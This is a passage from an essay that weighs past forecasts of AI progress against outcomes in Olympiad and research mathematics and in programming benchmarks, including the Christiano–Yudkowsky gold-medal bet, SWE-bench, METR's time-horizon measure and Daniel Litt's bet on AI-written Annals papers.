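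Participants did respond to news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above Minerva's recent result, which most of them had apparently not heard about. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress. Arguments about long-run dangers had much less effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

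### A bet on Olympiad gold

The Olympiad is much harder than MATH. Teams of up to six school students sit one paper on each of two days, with four and a half hours for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Contestants have to write a complete proof for each problem, not just find the right answer.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued about when AI would win gold. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of the question. After looking at past problems and how many points a medal required, he raised his estimate considerably. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

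Christiano gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most cases, in one of those years. He thought gold was more likely because programs can often use algebra to mechanically solve geometry problems and certain inequalities that take people real insight. In a year with several such problems and a low threshold for gold, a program might collect enough points without being good at anything else. One commenter, who had helped choose problems for another competition, thought this made gold much more likely than Christiano estimated. The commenter argued that a specialised program might have scored 35 points at the 2015 Olympiad without coming close to solving problem 6.

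The two men bet for credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits. One bit means that an observer should double how much they trust one forecaster relative to the other. The arithmetic compares the probabilities that each had given to what happened:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI won gold, Christiano had given this a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, so Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

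The terms are fair, even though Christiano would have needed to win about eight bets like this to make up for losing one. He stood to gain little because both men expected no gold, so that outcome would hardly distinguish them. The break-even probability of gold is a little under 12%. If the true chance was 8%, Christiano would come out ahead on average, and if it was 16%, Yudkowsky would.

One bit is weak evidence for trusting one forecaster over the other. Christiano originally wrote that an observer who trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. He later moved this to a footnote and softened it, because neither of them had thought about the question for very long. A commenter suggested that 1.05 times as much would be more sensible. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had said only that gold was at least 16% likely, which is far from predicting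 it.

Christiano said that an AI winning Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### From silver to gold

On Metaculus, the median date for an AI to win Olympiad gold moved closer every year.

| Forecast made in | Median date for gold |
|---|---|
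| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

Most of the change in the forecast came in the first year, which ended with the release of Minerva. By July 2022 the forecast was already within four years of the actual date. At about the same time, the XPT superforecasters gave Olympiad gold by 2025 almost no chance.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had earned a silver-medal score of 28 points by solving four of that year's six Olympiad problems. The systems worked in formal languages, which let a computer check every step of a proof. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that they took two to three days, far longer than the students get.

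People had been betting on the Christiano–Yudkowsky question since February 2022 on Manifold, a site where users trade with play money. The early prices don't mean much, since one trader alone pushed the probability from 58% down to 40%. That trader complained that the money would be stuck for years. The price jumped by at least 20 percentage points around the time of the silver medal. But in 2025, before the next Olympiad, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was at only 45%.

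Before the contest, Christiano posted terms for settling the bet. An AI could write its proofs in a formal language or in ordinary English. It could try many approaches, but had to submit a single proof for each problem and finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the questions, and there would be no partial credit. A repeat of the 2024 attempt would have failed because it exceeded the time limit, however many problems it solved. Christiano also wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he'd expected.

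On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Each earned 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, which 67 of the 630 students also reached, according to The Express Tribune. Google had replaced its specialised systems with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model, which worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. The Manifold price went to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The market resolved as yes after Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

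| Forecaster | Made in | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | At least 16% | 0.71 or better |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold traders | 2025, before the contest | 45% | 0.30 |

The Manifold traders had three more years of evidence, so their score isn't comparable with the others. In 2022, Christiano, who lost the bet, gave gold over three times the probability that the superforecasters did, and he made his forecast before Minerva was released.

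Google DeepMind's result was better verified than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind (2025) had Olympiad coordinators grade and certify its solutions. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not enter the competition. OpenAI tested its model on the problems itself, and three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. OpenAI published the proofs, and nobody seems to have found a mistake that would have lost it the medal.

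The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different concern, that it's hard to compare an AI with a human contestant without knowing how much help the AI had. Students who could spend days on each problem, work as a team and submit only their best attempt would do far better than they would under exam conditions. Google, for example, had helped its model by giving it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His point matters a lot for claims that AI is as good as a gold medallist, but less for the forecasts, because Christiano's terms allowed a system to generate many candidate proofs and choose between them.

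### Whether the gold was news

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the 2025 problems happened to be a poor test. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy by Olympiad standards and 50 is "brutal". An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the first five were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

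The winning models solved the first five and failed on the sixth. AI had already solved harder problems than any of those five.

| System | Contest | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Olympiad, 2024 | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Think | US Olympiad, 2025 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of four attempts | Olympiad, 2025 | 25 |
| Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal models | Olympiad, 2025 | 25 |

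The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, most weakens the case that the gold was a breakthrough. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the hardest of the five, and got much of the credit on two others. Epoch AI concluded that the best models' ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", a conclusion people could have reached before the contest.

The solutions also looked familiar. Problem 3 can be solved by trying the obvious things in order, which both gold-medal models did. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, who can see that removing a line from one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in a sentence, but the models proved it with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't visualize the triangle.

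Epoch AI concedes that the gold was some evidence of reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs with no gaps in the logic, which is much more reliable than solving a medium problem once in four attempts. This is difficult because a computer can't automatically check a proof written in English, as it can a formal proof or the answer to a MATH problem. OpenAI's researchers said they had found a general way of training models on tasks whose results are hard to verify, but outsiders couldn't test that claim at the time.

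Epoch AI's argument about what AI could do is persuasive, but it makes the forecasts look worse. If the ability was already visible in May 2025, traders who put the chance of gold at 45% had not paid enough attention to it. Their mistake is partly excusable because nobody knew in advance that the problems would be so favourable to the models. On an exam with two hard problems, the models might well have solved only four. But the threshold for gold also falls in difficult years, and four solutions are sometimes enough.

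Christiano was right about the hardest problem. Problem 6 in 2025 asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that would cover a large grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. No language model found the right number, let alone proved it. His 4% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.002, compared with 0.85 for his forecast on gold. He had expected AI to gain points through mechanical work long before it could solve a problem that needed a new idea, and that is roughly what happened, though progress was faster than he expected.

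A perfect score took one more year. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its own system. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the organisers graded its solutions and that it allowed no human help.

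Other systems may also have been capable of it. According to The Standard, the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each, though this was a private test without official grading. A perfect score leaves no room for improvement, and researchers who wanted to tell the best models apart were already using harder tests such as FrontierMath.

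## Writing code and doing software engineering

As with competition mathematics, a computer can check many programming answers, here by running the code. This makes programming easy to train AI on and to score. Most forecasts about short, checkable programming tasks predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2025, however, several people who expected very fast progress predicted too much, and studies of working programmers found smaller gains than the test scores suggested.

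### Simple programs

One task in the 2016 survey was to write short, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast of a 50% chance within 8.2 years, or by mid-2024. Respondents who answered with dates expected this slightly later. Their median answers, listed in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), were a 10% chance within three years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty, though only 17 people answered this way.

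OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model with extra training on public code, in the summer of 2021. Given a description of a small Python function, Codex wrote a version that passed all the tests 29% of the time. With a hundred tries per problem, it produced at least one working version for 70% of them. A straight line between the survey's three-year and ten-year answers puts 2021 at about the 23rd percentile, so the forecast was too slow but not badly wrong. The forecast looks better still if the question is read strictly, because the question seems to have been about working out an algorithm from a specification, and Codex's training data contained many copies of quicksort.

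Metaculus also asked when AI would learn to program. In its essay on AI milestones, Metaculus reported that this happened even sooner than the community's fairly early forecast, and called it a clear surprise. The essay's author added that Codex could rarely write working code for anything complicated, but thought the community was also too pessimistic about a harder programming question that was still open.

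### Programming contests

In a programming contest, entrants write short programs to solve puzzles, and the organisers run each program on hidden test cases. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, wrote up to a million candidate programs per puzzle. It threw away those that failed the examples in the puzzle's description, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. In simulated entries to ten contests it finished around the middle of the field. Less than three years later, OpenAI's o3 model had a contest rating in the top 0.2%.

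At one point, Metaculus forecasters put the median date for AI gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, in early 2026. OpenAI announced a gold-level score in August 2025. Its system ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants and had the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. The forecast was better than the gap of about six months suggests, because the contest takes place once a year, in summer, and a median of early 2026 therefore meant roughly even odds that AI would win gold by the 2025 contest.

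Forecasters did much worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult contest problems. In late 2025, the LEAP panel's median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the advance was smaller than the jump in the top score. Luck probably doesn't explain the miss, though, because a model that could solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time.

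### SWE-bench

Contest puzzles are short and self-contained, whereas most programmers work on large bodies of code that other people wrote. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, was an attempt to test models on that kind of work. It uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects, along with the changes that resolved them. A model is given the text of a report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its work. After the model's changes, the code must pass the tests that failed before the fix and those that check that everything else still works.

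When SWE-bench was released, the best model solved 2% of its problems. Some of the rest were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

| Date | System | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33% |
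| December 2024, before o3 | Amazon Q Developer Agent | 55% |
| December 2024 | o3 | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |

After scores rose sharply in 2024, forecasters overestimated how far they would rise in 2025. In one survey taken around the time o3 was announced, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%.

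In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a solution failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the programmer would have had to guess. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that weren't in the description.

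The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems and their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three leading models for knowledge of the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some solutions or descriptions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. It had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly.

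The flaws may partly explain why the forecast of 88% was too high. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, and if a model could solve none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Epoch AI doubted that flaws had held scores down, citing estimates that only 5–10% of the problems had errors and noting that at least one model had solved 87% of them. But models may have memorized some of those solutions, so the 87% figure isn't conclusive. Either way, a seven-point gap near the top of this benchmark is weak evidence about whether forecasters misjudged AI's ability to program.

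OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found less contamination. Another approach is to combine many benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index. Such an index can rank models, but its units don't correspond to any particular amount of work.

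### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure with more intuitive units, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the curve gives the chance of success as

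1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8. On an eight-hour task, the same curve would give GPT-5 about a one-in-four chance.

The professionals are new to the code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

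| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1½ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a working week |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend such a trend by multiplying the starting horizon by 2^(m/d), where m is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, then about 4.8 hours, the forecast for 12 months later would be 4.8 × 2^(12/7), or about 16 hours, if the horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the forecast would be 4.8 × 2³, or about 38 hours, which is close to a working week.

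These forecasts therefore depend on the doubling time, and in 2025 it was hard to tell whether the recent acceleration would last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The faster rate continued, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra, reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. Forecasters who extended only the latest part of the trend did well, while those who extended the whole trend since 2019 predicted slower progress than occurred.

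### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

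Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. The median expert forecast was therefore in line with METR's original trend rather than the faster recent one. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The final result is not yet known, but it will probably be well above the forecasts. GPT-5's 80% horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours, twice what the experts expected.

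The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 to eight hours by about September 2027, so the experts must have expected progress to slow or METR to have trouble measuring it.

### Whether METR can still measure it

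METR had trouble measuring long time horizons, starting with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that model. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. When METR later added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

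Because there are so few hard tasks, the results also depend more on how METR analyses them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but changed those of older ones less. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, the next model in the series, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

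Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive, and models improve in the meantime. METR staff, quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, said that they and Epoch AI had built a set of long tasks called MirrorCode, but that models seemed to have partly mastered it before it was finished.

METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The working-week figure comes from this update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

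The trend in time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

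Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This is a reason to distrust the earlier part of the trend, but it can't explain the acceleration since 2025, because the best models could already handle tasks longer than 30 minutes.

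Cotra suggests that very long tasks may not be a distinct kind of task. An hour of debugging one program is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A project that takes one person a year usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. If AI can reliably do two-week tasks, divide up work and keep good records, it might be able to handle software projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Even so, a 200-hour horizon might not be five times as impressive as a 40-hour one.

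The measure still shows roughly how fast AI is improving at well-defined software tasks, but it is no longer precise enough to show whether a forecast for a particular month was narrowly right or narrowly wrong.

### The people who expected speed

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

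As a forecast about software in general, which is the most natural reading, this was too early. In April 2025, the heads of Google and Microsoft put AI's share of their companies' code at roughly 30% and 20–30%, and the industry did not reach 90% by September. That October, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He hadn't originally specified whose code he meant, whether the share was of lines or finished products, or whether code counted if a person later rewrote it, and the forecast was about right on the narrowest reading.

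The share of code that AI writes is also a weaker measure of productivity than it seems. If programmers spend a third of their time writing code, and AI does 90% of that instantly, their work still takes 70% as long. They would finish about 1.4 times as much in the same time, not ten times as much.

In April 2025, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with more precise milestones. It described one fast path they considered plausible, though their median dates were generally later. In the scenario, coding agents in mid-2025 make large changes on their own but are unreliable, and score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, AI speeds up a leading company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In March 2027, the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming task the best engineers can, but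 faster and more cheaply.

Progress on SWE-bench was slower than forecast. The best score was about 75% in August 2025, according to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), and it was still below 85% at the end of the year. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario's steepest curve had the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by August 2025, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that.

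A February 2026 self-assessment of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The qualitative predictions were easier to satisfy, since the scenario described coding agents in 2025 as useful but unreliable, which nobody disputes. At 65% of the pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman coder would become about 35, moving its arrival from March 2027 to early 2028.

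The 50% speed-up is harder to grade. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study that found AI might be doubling the rate of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that is right, the milestone was met in 2026, though perhaps not early in the year. But METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, released that month, could fully automate AI research and development.

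### Real developers

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts forecast 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

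This is one of the clearest overpredictions in the record, because every group got even the direction of the effect wrong. But the result applies to programmers who already knew their projects thoroughly, which left less for AI to add, and who were using models from early 2025.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original group were now about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The true gains were probably larger than the measured ones, because many programmers didn't want to work without AI and some held back the tasks where they thought it would help most.

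Passing tests is also a lower standard than most projects require. METR asked maintainers of some SWE-bench projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests, and they rejected about half, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions. Human contributors can usually revise their work after such a review, but the models had no chance to, so the rejections don't prove that the models couldn't have produced acceptable fixes.

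Newer models had not closed the gap by late 2026. For its November update, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

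## Research mathematics and open problems

Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, the open problems that research mathematicians work on have not been solved by anyone, and they may turn out to be false or impossible to settle. Most forecasters expected it to be many years before AI could solve them, and in the spring of 2026 that still looked right. By the end of November, AI had solved hundreds of them and had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Metaculus forecasters had expected to stay open until 2035.

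### Two survey questions from 2016

In the 2016 survey, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do two tasks in advanced mathematics. Their median forecast was 35 years, or about 2051, for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. It was 50 years, or about 2066, for routinely thinking up and proving, without help, theorems good enough for the top journals.

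AI had probably reached the survey's Putnam milestone by 2025. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. The exam had been public for almost a year, and the model didn't work under exam conditions. The survey's date still looks about 25 years too late.

It is less clear whether AI has completed the second task, and on a strict reading it may not have. AI now proves theorems that top journals would publish, and if that were the whole task, the forecast would have been 40 years too late. But AI has mostly answered questions that people had already asked. In September 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still thought that models struggled to build theories and identify the right questions, according to the summary of a conversation in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026).

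### FrontierMath

By 2024 the best models were close to mastering tests such as MATH, so Epoch AI had mathematicians write several hundred new problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath. Many would take a specialist hours or days. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a computer can check and a model is unlikely to guess. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. Terence Tao, who looked at some of the hardest problems, expected them to remain too hard for AI "for several years at least".

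The next month OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI later released. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems that was the hardest part of the benchmark. The best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after adding it.

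Epoch AI also keeps a list of unsolved problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 forecasters predicted how many problems the list would show as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. They gave about a 63% chance to one or fewer, 29% to exactly two and 8% to more than two. The answer was one or fewer. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast of that outcome, their prediction earns a respectable Brier score of 0.14.

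### Dates for the Millennium Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The remaining six include the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, and P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

Metaculus has several questions about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems. In about November 2024, 73 forecasters gave AI a 1% chance of solving one before July 2025, in answer to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa). That was a good forecast, though an easy one with so little time left. The longer-range questions are more informative. The later figures here come from a copy of *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor,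 2020) and the related questions listed beside it.

| Metaculus question | About November 2024 | About November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves the next Millennium Problem | 40% | 38% |
| Date of the next solution, by anyone | October 2031 | September 2031 |
| Date of a solution by an AI working independently | October 2039 | June 2035 |
| Date for the Riemann hypothesis | Not listed | December 2059 |

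The forecasts in the first two rows barely changed in a year when AI went from silver-medal to gold-medal results at the Olympiad. Only the date for an independent AI solution moved earlier. That question had few forecasters, and they disagreed widely. In a copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), the combined forecast of 18 people had a median of August 2035, with a 27% chance of a date before 2030 and a 25% chance of one after October 2044.

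### Litt's bet

The best-documented change of mind is that of Litt, a University of Toronto professor whom many people regard as a sceptic about AI mathematics. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025) gives the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. For Besiroglu to win, the best models must be able, by March 2030, to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They must do so without detailed mathematical guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt is the judge. He gave Besiroglu odds of three to one, which are fair if AI has a 25% chance of meeting these terms.

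That July, after the Olympiad golds, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. Some months later he explained his reasons to Epoch AI. He asked models for ideas whenever he thought about an open problem, and their suggestions were almost always nonsense. He hadn't seen them make an interesting new definition or develop a new technique. He now thought 25% was a little low for his bet. But he gave the Riemann hypothesis only about a 15% chance of being solved in the next ten years, and predicted that AI would solve no Millennium Problems on its own in that time.

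In February 2026 Litt wrote that he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models", and that his tone had been further off than his predictions. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, already favored Besiroglu in December 2025, when they gave him a 56% chance of winning. By April 2026 they gave him 63%.

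### From February to September 2026

AI produced some new mathematics in 2025, but most of it was minor. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. It slightly beat the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* ranks AI above students and below professors at the end of 2025.

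The first organised test on research questions was First Proof, in February 2026. Mathematicians chose ten questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants a week to answer them. The models solved over half, with varying amounts of human help. Litt thought they had solved perhaps eight between them, but complained that they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade a second round, in which four AI systems between them gave passing answers to seven of ten problems.

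People were also trying models on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. Thomas Bloom had put over a thousand on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced what he thought was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, someone noticed that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another, and nobody found an earlier solution to that one.

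Success rates were still low in May, when a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model used ideas from a distant part of number theory. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof came close.

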